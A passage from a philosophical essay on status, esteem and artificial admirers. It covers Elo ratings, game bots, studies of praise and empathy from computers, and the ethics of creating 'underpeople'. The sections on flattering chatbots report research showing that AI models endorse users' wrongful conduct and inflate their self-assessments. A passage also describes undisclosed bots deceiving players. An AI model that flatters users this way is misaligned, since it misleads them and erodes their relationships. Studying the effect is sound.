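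Seasons give people repeated chances to win. If 100 equally good players compete for one title a year, each has about a 51 per cent chance (1 − 0.99^70) of winning at least once in seventy years. If they aren't equally good, the same few will keep winning, unless handicaps make up the difference. Seasons also help the champions by giving them something to win again. Without that, they could fall into what Suits calls the "Alexandrian condition", after Alexander the Great, in which people who have succeeded at everything feel despair instead of satisfaction.

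Chess and many online games rate players with a formula devised by the physicist Arpad Elo. If players A and B have ratings R_A and R_B, A's expected score is

E_A = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400)),

where a win counts as 1, a draw as a half and a loss as 0. Equal opponents each expect 0.5. If A is 200 points ahead, the power of ten is 10^(−0.5), or about 0.316, so A expects 1/1.316, which is about 0.76, and B expects 0.24. After the game, each player's rating changes by K(S − E), where S is the actual score, E is the expected score, and K is a constant that controls how fast ratings move. With K = 20, the favourite gains about 5 points for a win and loses about 15 for a defeat. The opponent's rating changes by the same amount in the opposite direction, so the total number of points stays the same.

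Matchmaking systems use such ratings to find opponents of similar strength, so a player who improves wins more often only for a while. Suppose a player rated 1500 practises until she deserves 1700. At first she scores 76 per cent, but her rating rises as she wins, and the system finds her stronger opponents. After about 25 games her rating has risen halfway to 1700, and eventually she is back to scoring 50 per cent. She can see her progress in her rating but not in how often she wins. If losing hurts her more than winning pleases her, the games themselves will disappoint her however good she becomes.

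Levels avoid this disappointment because they only rise. In a typical role-playing game, players collect experience points and never lose them, so everyone who keeps playing reaches the top level. The average level can increase, while the average rating can't unless new points enter the system. But once most players have reached the top level, it no longer distinguishes anyone, and designers often add more levels. A high rating is good evidence of skill, while a high level may only show that someone has played a lot. Giving people both might work fairly well, with a level to mark long service and a rating for those who want to know how good they are.

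In *Social Status and Badge Design*, Immorlica, Stoddard and Syrgkanis (2015) model a website that rewards contributions with badges whose only value is the status they signal. The more users earn a badge, the less it is worth. They find that the scheme that produces the most contributions makes fine distinctions among some users and gives many others the same badge. Any near-optimal scheme must give many people the same badge if each further step in status is worth less to users than the one before, and must make fine distinctions if each further step is worth more.

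The designer of this website, like the designer in Moldovanu and colleagues' contests, wants output rather than happy users. A designer who cares about esteem should also consider what each badge shows about the user who earned it. A badge for answering a hundred questions well gives other users a reason to respect its owner, but one for logging in a hundred days in a row doesn't.

### Does standing in a game make people happier?

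Players react to their place in a game. In *Insights into Sexism*, Kasumovic and Kuznekoff (2015) studied matches of the shooting game Halo 3 in which teammates heard either a male or a female voice. Less skilled men were more hostile to the female voice and submissive towards the male one. The researchers suggest that low-status men felt threatened by a woman who might outrank them. A game that gives its best players standing may also make its worst players unpleasant to others.

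The evidence on well-being is mostly about playing games rather than having standing in them. *Time Spent Playing Video Games Is Unlikely to Impact Well-Being* (Vuorre et al., 2022) followed 38,935 players of seven games, using publishers' records of how long they played, and found that playing time made little or no difference to their well-being. But an hour of play can include a promotion or a series of defeats, so this finding doesn't rule out an effect of standing. *The Motivational Pull of Video Games* (Ryan, Rigby and Przybylski, 2006) found that players who felt competent and free while playing enjoyed it more and tended to feel better afterwards. This doesn't show that standing has the same effect, because a player can feel competent against easy opponents without anybody respecting her.

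The best reason to expect status in a game to benefit players is still Anderson and colleagues' finding that respect in face-to-face groups predicts well-being. A guild that meets every evening may work in much the same way as a choir, but a ranking among strangers probably doesn't.

### Chess after the machines

In 1997, IBM's computer Deep Blue beat Kasparov, then the world champion, in a match. Chess programs are now far stronger than any person. The best are rated above 3,600 on lists based on games between computers, while Magnus Carlsen, the highest-rated human, was at about 2,840 in 2025. The scales aren't strictly comparable, but if they were, an 800-point deficit would give the human an expected score of 1/(1 + 10^2) per game, or about one point in a hundred games.

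People still admire human chess players. Chess.com announced its 100 millionth member in December 2022 and its 200 millionth in 2025, although many accounts are inactive and some people have several. Gukesh Dommaraju became world champion in 2024, at eighteen, in a match with a $2.5 million prize fund. Spectators can now use a program to see which moves were mistakes, so their admiration is better informed than it was before 1997.

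People admire chess players for finding good moves themselves, and a stronger machine doesn't make that any easier. The reaction to cheats is better evidence of this admiration than the membership figures, which the pandemic and a popular television series about chess also helped raise. Someone who secretly copies a program's moves plays better chess than anyone alive, but is punished instead of praised when caught. In 2019, officials caught the grandmaster Igors Rausis using a phone in a toilet during a tournament, and the international chess federation later took away his title and banned him for six years.

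The players themselves may feel differently. Lee Sedol, one of the greatest players of the board game Go, lost to the program AlphaGo in 2016 and retired three years later. He said that even if he became number one, there was "an entity that cannot be defeated". The public still esteemed him, and his rank among humans hadn't changed, but he had wanted to be the best there was. Chess also had centuries of tradition behind it when programs surpassed human players. It might be harder to attract an audience for the human champions of a new game in which programs were better from the start.

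### Winning against programs

Programs can also fill the bottom places that every ranking has, since they don't mind losing. Suppose that 100 people share a ranking with 100 bots, programs that play as if they were people, and that the bots always finish below the people. The average person then outranks about 75 per cent of the other players instead of 50 per cent. Bots can raise people's Elo ratings too. A bot that joins with 1,200 points and loses until it has 700 leaves 500 points for the other players.

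Some companies already use bots. Epic Games announced in 2019 that it was adding them to Fortnite, a shooting game in which up to 100 players fight until one is left. It said people would meet fewer bots as they got better, and none in competitive modes. Players therefore know that they may be facing bots, but not which opponents are bots. Hiding the use of bots altogether is worse, particularly when money is at stake. In 2023, customers sued AviaGames, which runs cash contests on phones, alleging that it had matched them with bots while telling them they were playing other people. The company denied it.

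A player might finish first in a hundred-player match without knowing that ninety of her opponents were bots. She didn't cheat, so by Suits's definition she really won. How much she achieved depends on how the bots play. If they are programmed to win and are hard to beat, other people could reasonably admire her for beating them. If they are programmed to miss because she lost her last three matches, her win was easier than it looked. In either case she outranked only nine people, so friends who admire her for outranking ninety-nine are mistaken.

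Programs that praise players can mislead them too, but undisclosed bots also falsify the record that other people use to decide whom to admire. Once players suspect this, they may doubt genuine victories, even those of people who never faced a bot. A utopia has no need to keep customers paying, but its designers might hide bots out of kindness, so that everyone could feel above average. They could instead use bots openly for practice and publish after every match which players were human.

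## Do people feel esteemed by admirers they know to be artificial?

A list of which players were human would keep the record accurate, but a player who reads it may enjoy her victory less. Praise may likewise please her less if she knows the admirer is artificial. A utopia could give each citizen a program that follows her work, remembers what she did last year and praises her intelligently, and could tell her exactly what the program is. Whether she would feel esteemed depends on what her brain responds to when someone admires her.

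### Two hypotheses

One hypothesis is that the brain recognizes persons by rough cues, perhaps a face, a voice or a fitting reply, because a reliable test for humanity would be too complicated for natural selection to build in. People already treat pets, and sometimes objects, as if they were persons. If feelings of status depend on the same cues, an artificial being that displayed them strongly could make someone feel admired, possibly more than a human could. Supporters of this view admit that many people might find such company abhorrent at first, but expect those at the bottom of a utopia's hierarchies to try it and then enjoy it. The "Rubber Souls" proposal, in which artificial beings would permanently fill the lowest places, relies on much the same psychology.

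The rival hypothesis is that people learn the concept of status itself. *Evolution did a surprising good job at aligning humans...to social status*, a post on the forum LessWrong, points out that the marks of status vary as much as human cultures do, yet people recognise them, and some spend decades on careers that would have meant nothing to their distant ancestors. A short list of built-in cues could hardly pick out both military success and a scientist's citation count. The post doesn't discuss artificial admirers, but someone who understands what status is can presumably also tell when something only looks like it, and so might place little value on a fan club of programs.

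The post also mentions a possible counterexample: people enjoy playing the hero in computer role-playing games. They know that the grateful villagers are programs, but they seem to like the gratitude anyway. One commenter doubts that a single concept of status guides people at all. For example, a boy may want to sit with the popular children at lunch and to become a film star without ever connecting the two wishes. The commenter suggests that people have an innate drive to believe that others like them. On this view, an artificial admirer would satisfy the drive only in people who believe that it likes them and count it among the "others".

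If crude cues control the feeling of being esteemed, telling people that an admirer is artificial should make little difference, and a machine's snub should hurt about as much as a person's. If the feeling depends on a learned concept, praise should please people much less once they know that a program wrote it. Both could be true at different moments, since someone might react to the cues at once and only later think about where the praise came from.

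### Early experiments with computers

*Silicon sycophants* (Fogg and Nass, 1997) reports an early test in which 41 people each worked with a computer on a shared task. One group received praise they believed reflected their work, another received the same kind of praise after learning that it had nothing to do with their performance, and a third received plain feedback. People who knew the praise was unrelated to their work felt better, rated their own performance higher and liked the computer more than those who got plain feedback. They responded much like the people who thought the praise was sincere.

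This is striking support for crude cues, since the flattery was only text on a screen and its recipients knew it was empty. But with about 14 people in each group, the experiment could easily have missed a difference between flattery and sincere praise. Adsets Information Weblog (2008) reproduces the abstract of a follow-up by Eun-Ju Lee, in which people played a trivia game with a computer that they knew might give wrong answers. Flattery improved their opinion of the computer only if a cartoon character accompanied the text, and only among women. It also made participants more suspicious of what the computer told them.

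When a teacher praises a pupil lavishly for an easy task, the pupil may conclude that the teacher thinks he is slow. In an experiment that the education researcher Punya Mishra published in 2006 and revisits in *AI's Honey Trap* (2024), a computer gave the feedback instead. The participants mostly took its praise at face value and didn't reason about what it must think of them. Computers may therefore be able to please people with praise that would be insulting from a human. But the result also suggests that the participants didn't feel esteemed, because a person who feels esteemed has some idea of what the admirer believes about her.

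People also behave differently towards a partner they believe to be human. In *Media Inequality in Conversation*, Shechtman and Horowitz had participants hold a structured text conversation with a computer program, and told some of them they were talking to a person. Those participants put more effort into the conversation and did more to build a relationship. The program's messages gave both groups similar cues, so the difference came from what they believed about their partner.

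Experiments on exclusion provide stronger evidence that people respond to crude social cues. In *How low can you go?*, Zadro, Williams and Richardson (2004) used Cyberball, an online game in which the participant and two other players throw a ball to one another. After a few throws, the others stop throwing to the participant. Excluded participants report less self-esteem, belonging and control, and a weaker sense that their existence is meaningful. The effect was comparable when participants believed that a computer controlled the other players. In a second study, exclusion still hurt when the experimenters said that the other players, human or computer, had to follow a script.

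Other experimenters found that exclusion by members of a group the participant despises hurts no less than exclusion by members of the participant's own group. People evidently don't first consider whether they value the opinion of those excluding them. But they may not react to praise in the same way. Losing the group's protection could be fatal for our ancestors, so a brain that raised too many false alarms about exclusion would have done better than one that missed a real threat. Feeling accepted when they weren't would have had no such advantage. It might therefore be easier for a machine to make people feel rejected than admired.

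### Feeling heard by AI

Modern language models imitate a sympathetic person much better than earlier programs did, and researchers have tested them mostly on empathy. The most common experimental design separates the effect of who wrote a message from the effect of who the reader thinks wrote it. Yin, Jia and Wakslak (2024), in *AI can help people feel heard*, asked people to describe a situation they were dealing with. Each person received a reply written by an AI or a human and labeled, sometimes falsely, as one or the other. The AI's replies made people feel more heard than the human replies did, but people felt less heard when they believed a reply came from AI.

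The two effects were about the same size, so they nearly cancelled out, Wakslak explains in Medical Xpress' *Artificial intelligence can help people feel heard, study finds* (2024). People who knew they were reading an AI's reply felt about as heard as people who knew they were reading a human's, though some felt uneasy when they learned that a reply came from an AI. The penalty was smaller among people with a favourable view of AI. This fits the learned-concept hypothesis better than the crude-detector one, since a crude detector shouldn't respond to a reader's opinions about technology.

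Rubin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Comparing the value of perceived human versus AI-generated empathy*, measured how labelling a reply as human or AI affects the people who read it. In nine studies with 6,282 participants, an AI wrote every reply, but the researchers attributed some to humans. Participants found the replies labelled as human more empathic and supportive, and had more positive feelings after reading them. Those who suspected that the supposed human had used AI found the reply less empathic, even though nobody had suggested this to them.

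The label had a modest effect. In the first of these studies, readers in the "human" group rated empathy 0.34 standard deviations higher. If both sets of ratings follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen reader from that group gives a higher rating than one from the "AI" group about 60 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent if the label made no difference. Zhao (2025), in *Replication of Study 1a by Rubin et al. (2025, Nature Human Behaviour)*, repeated the study as a student project with a newer model and 272 usable participants, and found a difference of 0.47 standard deviations. Even so, participants who thought an AI had replied rated the reply above 8 out of 10 for empathy.

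Neither hypothesis does well as a complete explanation. The learned-concept hypothesis explains why identical words lose some of their value when readers attribute them to a machine. It doesn't explain why the words keep so much of that value, unless readers were judging only how well the reply was written. For example, a person can rate a greetings card as very warm without feeling that it cares about her.

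Zhao's replication also separated three aspects of empathy. The label clearly affected whether readers thought the responder shared their feelings and cared about them. Its effect on whether they thought the responder understood them was smaller and statistically uncertain (p = .078). Artificial admirers may therefore be able to make people feel esteemed, because esteem depends more on understanding than on warmth. A violinist might take a program's assessment of her playing seriously even if she thought it felt nothing, as chess players do with an engine's assessment of their moves. But she might then be pleased that she had played well rather than that somebody admired her.

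People may also judge differently when they are only observers. In *Third-party evaluators perceive AI as more compassionate than expert humans* (2025), 556 participants rated replies written to other people. They rated the AI's replies as more compassionate than those of trained crisis responders, even when they knew which were which. A citizen's neighbours may agree that her artificial admirer writes well without thinking any better of her.

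A human admirer who gets help from AI may lose credit too. In *Influence of believed AI involvement on the perception of digital medical advice* (2024), readers rated medical advice 0.27 standard deviations less empathic when it was labelled as written by an AI than when it was labelled as written by a human. The drop was almost as large (0.26) when the advice was labelled as the work of a human and an AI together. A utopia that gave everyone a program to help them compliment their friends could therefore make the compliments less welcome.

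### Choosing a human anyway

Designers also need to know whether people would choose artificial admirers over human ones. Wenger, Cameron and Inzlicht (2026), in *People choose to receive human empathy despite rating AI empathy higher*, let participants choose between human and AI replies and always truthfully told them who had written the reply. In the first three studies, people imagined themselves in situations such as arriving at their parents' house to find that their father had died. They chose between a deck of cards marked "human" and one marked "AI", read a reply and rated it. In the fourth, they described events from their own lives and received replies written for them.

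| Study | People | Choices of a human | Rating advantage of AI replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Online adults, imagined events | 152 | 57.1% | 0.89 |
| 2. Students, imagined events | 196 | 57.8% | 0.84 |
| 3. Students, selected high-quality human replies | 195 | 62.1% | 0.21 |
| 4. Online adults, events from their own lives | 148 | 58.4% | 0.26 |

The last column, in points on a seven-point scale, refers to how heard people felt, except in the first study, where it combines several ratings of quality. People preferred humans but felt slightly more heard by AI. They rated only the replies they had chosen, so the AI's ratings came from people who were willing to hear from an AI at that moment, which probably raised those ratings somewhat. The preference for humans wasn't overwhelming, and in the first and fourth studies about a quarter of participants chose AI most of the time.

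Rubin and colleagues also found that people consistently chose humans when they wanted emotional engagement. According to The Jerusalem Post's *Study*, participants would wait days for a human reply rather than get an immediate one from a chatbot. They may care about more than how a reply makes them feel, or they may just expect a human reply to feel better. Wenger and colleagues' ratings suggest that this expectation is often wrong.

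One explanation for the preference, reported in the Association for Psychological Science's *Seeking Empathy in the Age of AI*, is that people value empathy partly because the other person has chosen to spend time and energy on them, which a chatbot doesn't do. Wenger and colleagues' results complicate this. Participants felt more heard when they thought the responder had made an effort, but they believed that the AI had made more effort than the humans. Although they knew when they were dealing with an AI, they may have judged effort by the length or care of the writing, without considering that an AI could produce it in seconds.

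Effort may matter even more for status than for empathy. A famous violinist who stays behind to praise a student could have gone home, so the student learns that the violinist thought her playing was worth the time. She can't learn this from a program that is available to everyone. Most people who want esteem want it from particular people, but no experiment described here tested praise from someone whose good opinion is hard to win. The human replies came from research assistants, crisis responders and online strangers.

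### Flattering chatbots

Studies of sycophancy, the tendency of chatbots to agree with and flatter their users, come closer to admiration. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, first measured how common it is. From an online forum where people ask whether they behaved badly, they picked posts whose human readers largely agreed that the poster had. One poster, for example, had left rubbish in a park that had no bins. Scientific American's *AI chatbots are suck-ups, and that may be affecting your relationships* reports that AI models endorsed the posters' behaviour in 51 per cent of these cases on average.

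Cheng and colleagues then ran experiments with more than 2,000 people. Some read a flattering or less flattering reply to an imagined dispute, and others discussed a real past conflict of their own with a chatbot. The flattering replies made people surer that they were in the right and less willing to apologise or make amends, as Cheng (2025) had reported in a preprint. According to PsyPost, the effects remained after the researchers controlled for age, gender, personality and familiarity with AI.

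Approval from a known machine can therefore change what people think of themselves. But this could have happened without the participants feeling esteemed. They may have taken the chatbot's approval as evidence from a well-informed adviser, much as someone might trust a calculator without wanting it to like them. PsyPost also reports that the flattering chatbots rarely mentioned the other person's point of view, so participants heard a one-sided case as well as a compliment.

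Steve Rathje and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI Increases Attitude Extremity and Overconfidence*, measured something closer to people's sense of their own rank. In three experiments, 3,285 people discussed political questions with chatbots that agreed with them, disagreed with them or behaved normally. After talking to an agreeable chatbot, people were more likely to rate themselves better than average on traits such as intelligence and empathy. They also enjoyed the agreeable chatbots more and considered them unbiased.

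Flattering chatbots could persuade each of 100 people that they outrank at least 70 of the others, but at most 30 of them could be right. The false belief could also lose people real esteem, because someone who grows surer of being right and stops apologising will probably lose the respect of friends. They may then depend more on the chatbot for approval.

### A network with one human

SocialAI, an iPhone app that the developer Michael Sayman released in September 2024, offered people an audience of artificial admirers. It looked like Twitter, but each user was the only human on it. New users picked the kinds of followers they wanted, such as fans, supporters, sceptics or trolls, and bots of those kinds replied to every post within seconds. The app didn't pretend that the followers were people. Sayman said he wanted to help people feel heard and give them somewhere to reflect and get feedback.

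Many people wondered whether the app was a joke. Ars Technica linked it to the "dead internet theory", a conspiracy theory that bots produce most of what appears online. Others saw uses for it that don't require feeling popular, such as keeping a diary that answers back or trying out an argument before facing real critics. Choosing the followers may also weaken the feeling of being admired, because a user who has asked for fans already expects them to like her.

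The mockery also bears on the learned-concept hypothesis, because people learn what counts as status partly by seeing what impresses others. A user whose friends laughed at her ten thousand artificial followers would quickly learn that such followers didn't count. In a society where everyone had artificial followers and spoke of them with pride, a child might learn the opposite. Experiments on people who grew up without artificial admirers can't show how that child would feel.

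### How long the feeling lasts

Nearly all of these experiments measured a passing reaction. Fogg and Nass questioned people just after the task, and Cyberball lasts only a few minutes. Participants in the empathy studies usually rated a reply straight after reading it. Ong, Goldenberg and colleagues (2026) reviewed this research in *AI-Generated Empathy* and also found that people rated AI replies highly, rated them lower when they were labelled as AI, and preferred humans. According to APS Observer's *Teaching*, the review covered 23 studies and noted that many were short-term and bore little resemblance to a long relationship.

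The few longer studies concern chatbot use in general, not admiration from chatbots. Cathy Fang and colleagues (2025), in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, followed 981 people who used a chatbot for four weeks. Those who used it more each day tended to be lonelier and to socialise less with other people by the end. Zhao mentions her earlier research, which found that using AI companions on Character.AI was associated with lower well-being. Lonely people may turn to chatbots more, so neither result shows that the chatbots caused harm. But neither shows a lasting benefit like the one Anderson and colleagues found when business students gained the respect of people around them.

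The feeling of being esteemed could fade or grow with time. People soon stop noticing praise that arrives every day whatever they do, and Lee's participants grew suspicious of flattery within a single game. But people who like AI discount its replies less, and a program that has talked with someone for ten years could praise her in ways a stranger could not. To test this, researchers could give people either human or artificial admirers for a year, tell them which kind they had, and keep the praise equally well informed. They would then ask how respected people felt in ordinary weeks, not just after a compliment. Some of the admirers should be hard to please. If artificial critics who sometimes withheld praise satisfied people more than artificial fans did, the participants would be responding to more than the crude signs of a friendly person.

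## Could an admirer made to admire give real esteem, and would making one be wrong?

A violinist could enjoy the praise of artificial critics for years without anybody esteeming her, because esteem is a judgement and the critics may be unable to make one. If they can, somebody has built minds for her benefit, and she may owe those minds something. The boldest proposal for artificial company faces both difficulties.

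### Filling the lowest places

In "Rubber Souls", the blogger Bjartus Tomas notes that somebody has to come last in every status hierarchy. He argues that a utopia could fill the bottom places with beings who have no moral worth, perhaps because they aren't conscious. Humans could then compete for status as hard as they liked without making any person suffer. A supporter of the idea calls these beings underpeople and imagines them as a permanent underclass.

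Underpeople would raise everyone's standing in the same way as bots that always lose a game. With nine of them for every human, the average human would outrank 95 per cent of the population, and even the lowest human would outrank 90 per cent. But these figures matter only if people count the underpeople as part of the population. Nobody feels distinguished by outranking machines, which one commenter described as underpeople that already fill our factories, farms and mines.

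The supporter answers that people compare themselves with their own social circle, and relies on the hypothesis that crude cues decide who counts as a person. If so, someone would count underpeople who joined in her social life as company, and wouldn't see an emperor of the universe she never met as a rival. The supporter also expects future societies to be more local than ours. To a mind running a billion times faster than a human one, light would seem to travel only about 30 centimetres per second, or about a kilometre per hour. News from elsewhere would arrive so slowly that many separate cultures would form, each with its own hierarchies. This suggests that people would compare themselves with smaller groups, but not that they would care what underpeople think of them.

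Other bloggers replied in posts such as "Contra Rubber Souls" and "Contra the Yapping Grovelers". A commenter who had followed the exchange took its conclusion to be that underpeople would probably be bad for human nature. Croissanthology's *Should we automate discussion about utopia?* also warns against going too far in creating "masochistic non-sentient house elves". Kant similarly believed that a man who is cruel to animals becomes hard in his dealings with people. Someone who spends every evening among grovellers might start to expect grovelling from the neighbours. Nobody has tested this, and people order computer characters about for hours without obviously treating other people worse.

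A more serious problem is that the supporter describes the underpeople as having no moral worth but also says they might be pleased to be permanent yes-men. If a being can be pleased, its life can go well or badly, which is a common reason for thinking it has moral worth.

### The dilemma of the made admirer

People can easily switch between these two descriptions without noticing, because each supplies something the proposal needs. Suppose a designer builds an admirer for the violinist. If the admirer has no mind, it can produce words of praise, as a recording can produce the sound of applause, but she doesn't have its esteem because it doesn't judge her playing to be good.

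If the admirer has a mind and really does hear what is good in the violinist's playing, it probably has moral claims of its own. The designer has created it so that the violinist can have someone beneath her, and if this wrongs the admirer, her esteem depends on that wrong. An artificial admirer therefore seems either to give no esteem or to be wronged by its designer.

The argument rests on two weak assumptions, that only a being with moral claims can judge and that making a being to admire someone makes it inferior. "Inferior" can mean either low in rank or lacking recognition. A music student can admire a great violinist and rank far below her as a player while having the same rights. Underpeople rank last at everything and also lack recognition, but an admirer could rank low in one activity and still be fully recognized as a citizen. A designer who wanted only to provide an audience would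 therefore not need an underclass.

### Can something judge without a mind?

A stopwatch can measure a sprinter's speed, though nobody thinks it has a mind. A chess engine can measure something more complicated, which is how accurately a player chooses her moves. It compares each move with the best one it can find and gives the difference in hundredths of a pawn. The average over many games is a fair measure of her accuracy. The engine can also show that she defended a lost position brilliantly, which the result alone would not reveal.

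But both devices only supply evidence, which lets people who understand it esteem the sprinter or the chess player. This suggests using artificial judges more modestly, as scouts instead of admirers. A utopia could have programs listen to every amateur violinist and tell interested people about the good ones they had missed, leaving the admiration to those people.

Skill in music is harder to certify than skill in chess because no rule defines good playing. A program trained on critics' past verdicts could perhaps predict what the best critics would think of a new recording. If it predicted that they would be delighted, the violinist would have good evidence that she deserved their esteem, but they wouldn't esteem her for the recording until they heard it.

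Some philosophers would say that such a program does make judgements. Daniel Dennett, in *The Intentional Stance* (1987), holds roughly that a system has beliefs if attributing beliefs to it reliably predicts what it does. A program might meet this test without being conscious if it distinguished good playing from bad, gave reasons, and changed its verdict when someone pointed out a mistake. The violinist could then have the esteem of something that felt nothing, and the mindless half of the dilemma would fail.

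*Robots with Moral Status?* (2022), by the philosopher David DeGrazia, bases moral status on having interests and emphasises the difference between consciousness and sentience. A conscious being has experiences of some kind, while a sentient one has experiences that feel good or bad. If a being needs sentience to have interests, an admirer to whom nothing felt good or bad would have no moral status, even if it were conscious, and a designer could build thousands of such admirers without wronging any of them.

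An admirer that judges without feeling seems to be the best way out of the dilemma, but whether it works depends on how much a person wants from an admirer. If esteem is only a favourable judgement, an unfeeling judge can give it. A violinist who wanted an expert opinion might be satisfied with such a judge, but one who wanted to move somebody would not, because the judge can't enjoy the music or be moved by it.

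### Telling which admirers have no moral worth

A designer also has to know which beings are unfeeling, and nobody has a reliable test. In 2022, the Google engineer Blake Lemoine claimed that the language model LaMDA was sentient. Few researchers agreed, but *The coming robot rights catastrophe* (Blog of the APA, 2023) argues that it is unclear what LaMDA lacked, and that on some mainstream theories engineers are already close to building conscious systems. An admirer's words would be especially poor evidence of feeling, since its maker chose it for saying pleasing things.

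Even a small chance that the underpeople are sentient matters in a plan this large. Suppose a billion people share a utopia with nine billion underpeople, and there is a 5 per cent chance that the underpeople are sentient. The expected number of sentient beings at the bottom is then 450 million, compared with 100 million people in the bottom tenth before the plan. The comparison would favour the plan if sentient underpeople enjoyed their lives, but the proposal is supposed to work without settling that question.

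In *A Defense of the Rights of Artificial Intelligences*, Schwitzgebel and Garza (2015) recommend that designers avoid making AIs whose moral status is unclear, and that an AI provoke reactions that fit its real moral status. Under the second recommendation, a machine with no more moral status than a toaster shouldn't make its owner feel that she is hurting someone when she switches it off. Underpeople without moral status would violate this recommendation by design, because they can raise someone's standing only if she reacts to them as people.

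The computer scientist Joanna Bryson would object for a different reason. In *Robots Should Be Slaves*, she argues that people should build, sell and legally treat robots as slaves, meaning things that people own and use, rather than as "companion peers". She thinks engineers should avoid building anything that has claims on its owner. Her argument allows for tools such as forklift trucks, but counts against building an artificial courtier to make its owner feel superior to somebody.

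### Praise from someone one doesn't respect

Even if underpeople can judge and nobody wrongs them, their praise may not be worth having. G. W. F. Hegel gave the classic argument for this in *Phenomenology of Spirit* (1807). He imagines two people who are each certain of being free and independent. Each wants the other to recognise this but is unwilling to return the recognition, so they fight. A victor who killed his opponent would defeat his own purpose, since the dead can't recognise anybody. Instead, one comes to fear death more than submission and becomes the other's bondsman.

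The lord now has somebody who recognizes him. But he wanted recognition from an independent person, and he regards the bondsman as an instrument of his own will, so the bondsman's view doesn't count to him. The bondsman eventually does better in one respect, because he shapes things by his work and can see his own ability in them.

The philosopher Alexandre Kojève, who lectured on Hegel in Paris in the 1930s, made the lord's failure central to his reading. The master has risked his life for recognition and received it from someone he doesn't recognise. Kojève calls this a dead end, because the master can be satisfied only by recognition from someone he considers worthy of giving it. Acquiring more slaves won't help, and other masters would rather die than acknowledge a superior. Kojève concluded that the desire for recognition could be fully satisfied only in a universal state whose citizens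 all recognised one another.

Underpeople put their owners in the lord's position. If underpeople rank last in every hierarchy, they must have worse taste than any human, and a violinist who believes this has no reason to value their opinion of her playing. The inferiority that lets them raise her rank therefore makes them nearly useless as a source of esteem.

The argument is less secure as psychology. Plenty of tyrants seem to have enjoyed their flatterers, and the experiments on exclusion suggest that being excluded can hurt even when one despises the people doing it. Kojève's master may enjoy something other than the slave's opinion. A planter with many slaves gained standing among other planters, whose opinion he respected. But owning nine underpeople wouldn't distinguish anybody in a utopia that gave everyone nine.

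Hegel's argument also concerns recognition as a free person, but a violinist may want esteem only for her playing. She can value the opinion of a critic she dislikes, or of a gifted child, because each has a good ear. A created being could therefore give her worthwhile esteem if it really understood music and she respected its judgement.

In *On the Scope of 'Recognition'*, the philosopher Arto Laitinen (2010) separates the idea that recognition means responding properly to someone's qualities from the idea that it must be mutual. A machine that responded to a violinist's qualities for good reasons might meet the first condition. If recognition must be mutual, she can't get it from anything she treats as worthless, which is the problem Hegel's lord faces.

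In *Mutual Recognition in Human-Robot Interaction*, Ingar Brinck and Christian Balkenius (2020) defend a less demanding notion of recognition, in which a robot can acknowledge a person as an individual by attending to her, following her gaze and adapting its movements to hers. This may make the robot a better partner in a shared task. But a dog does as much for its owner without changing the owner's standing among the neighbours.

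### Praise that was certain to come

Even a competent admirer whom the violinist respects could tell her nothing about how well she played, if its maker guaranteed its praise in advance. Suppose 30 per cent of her performances are excellent, but she can't tell which, and an artificial fan praises them all. After it praises tonight's performance, she should still think there is a 30 per cent chance that she played excellently, because the fan would have praised her either way.

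Now suppose that she plays for a critic who praises 80 per cent of the excellent performances and 10 per cent of the others. The critic praises 31 per cent of her performances (0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.1), made up of 24 per cent that are excellent and 7 per cent that are not. Praise should therefore raise her confidence that she played excellently to about 77 per cent, and silence should lower it to about 9 per cent. If she reasons correctly, her average confidence remains 30 per cent, because the discouraging silences offset the informative praise.

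Guaranteed praise can still express esteem. A grandfather who loves everything his granddaughter plays may sincerely think it is good, and point out what he likes in each piece. But she can't use his praise to find out how well she played.

A utopia could therefore create critics who are free to withhold praise. Most towns have more musicians than good listeners, so critics with trained ears and unlimited patience could give real esteem to many musicians whom nobody had time to hear. The critics would do little for people who play badly, unless they also told those people honestly what had improved.

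But a designer could rig even a critic that often withholds praise. The economists Emir Kamenica and Matthew Gentzkow, in *Bayesian Persuasion* (2011), study how someone can influence another person by choosing what evidence that person will see. Their example is a prosecutor who chooses how to investigate a case but must report the result truthfully. The same mathematics applies to the violinist if she feels esteemed whenever she is at least half sure that she played excellently. A perfectly accurate critic praises her 30 per cent of the time. The designer can build one that praises every excellent performance and three in seven of the others. It praises her 60 per cent of the time, and half of the performances it praises are excellent, so she feels esteemed twice as often even if she knows exactly how it works.

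The critic can give her real esteem only if it praises what it hears because it thinks it is good, rather than at a rate its maker set for her comfort. A maker who wants the esteem to be real therefore can't promise her that the critic will like her.

### Does a willing admirer have a complaint?

A critic capable of such independent judgement may well have moral claims on us, so making one for somebody's benefit may be wrong. Most philosophers who discuss this question write about servants, but admiring someone on demand is a kind of service. In an article for the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, Danaher says that mindless machines trouble him no more than his washing machine does, and that the difficult case is a robot with a mind like a human's.

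In *Designing People to Serve*, the philosopher Steve Petersen defends making robots that want to serve. He observes that stories about robots combine the fantasy of willing servants with guilt about a new slavery. He imagines a "Person-o-Matic", a machine that can build a person with any character its user selects. If the user orders someone who loves doing laundry, and that person spends a happy life doing it, Petersen doubts that anyone has been wronged. Unlike a slave, who must act against his own wishes, this person does what he most wants to do.

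A common objection is that the same reasoning would let parents engineer a human child to be an eager servant. Petersen (2007), in *The ethics of robot servitude*, answers that few ethical theories can easily explain why even that would be wrong. The engineered child isn't worse off than she would otherwise have been, because without the engineering a different child would have existed. The wrong might instead lie in suppressing a human being's natural capacities, but that explanation doesn't apply to robots, which have no earlier nature to suppress. Petersen (2017), in *Is it good for them too?*, argues that being designed to serve may even be very good for the robot itself.

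If Petersen is right that it can be permissible to make beings who want to do laundry, the case for making music critics is stronger. A being that spends its time listening to music, learning to tell good from bad and talking to musicians has a more varied life than most servants, and arguably than many people.

Schwitzgebel and Garza, in *Designing AI with Rights, Consciousness, Self-Respect, and Freedom*, reply that happiness isn't enough. They argue that "human-grade" AI, meaning AI that deserves as much moral consideration as an ordinary person, should have self-respect and the freedom to explore values other than those its makers might impose. They worry most about AI that would cheerfully sacrifice itself for its creators' benefit. Douglas Adams's novels include a comic example, a cow that wants diners to eat it and recommends its own best cuts.

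Petersen's point that the servant is no worse off doesn't answer Schwitzgebel and Garza's demand for self-respect. If a being's life matters as much as a human's but the being believes it matters less, its maker has made it wrong about its own worth. That is objectionable even if the being is happy and no worse off. Like Huxley's contented Epsilons, it can't complain, because its maker removed the attitude that would lead it to do so.

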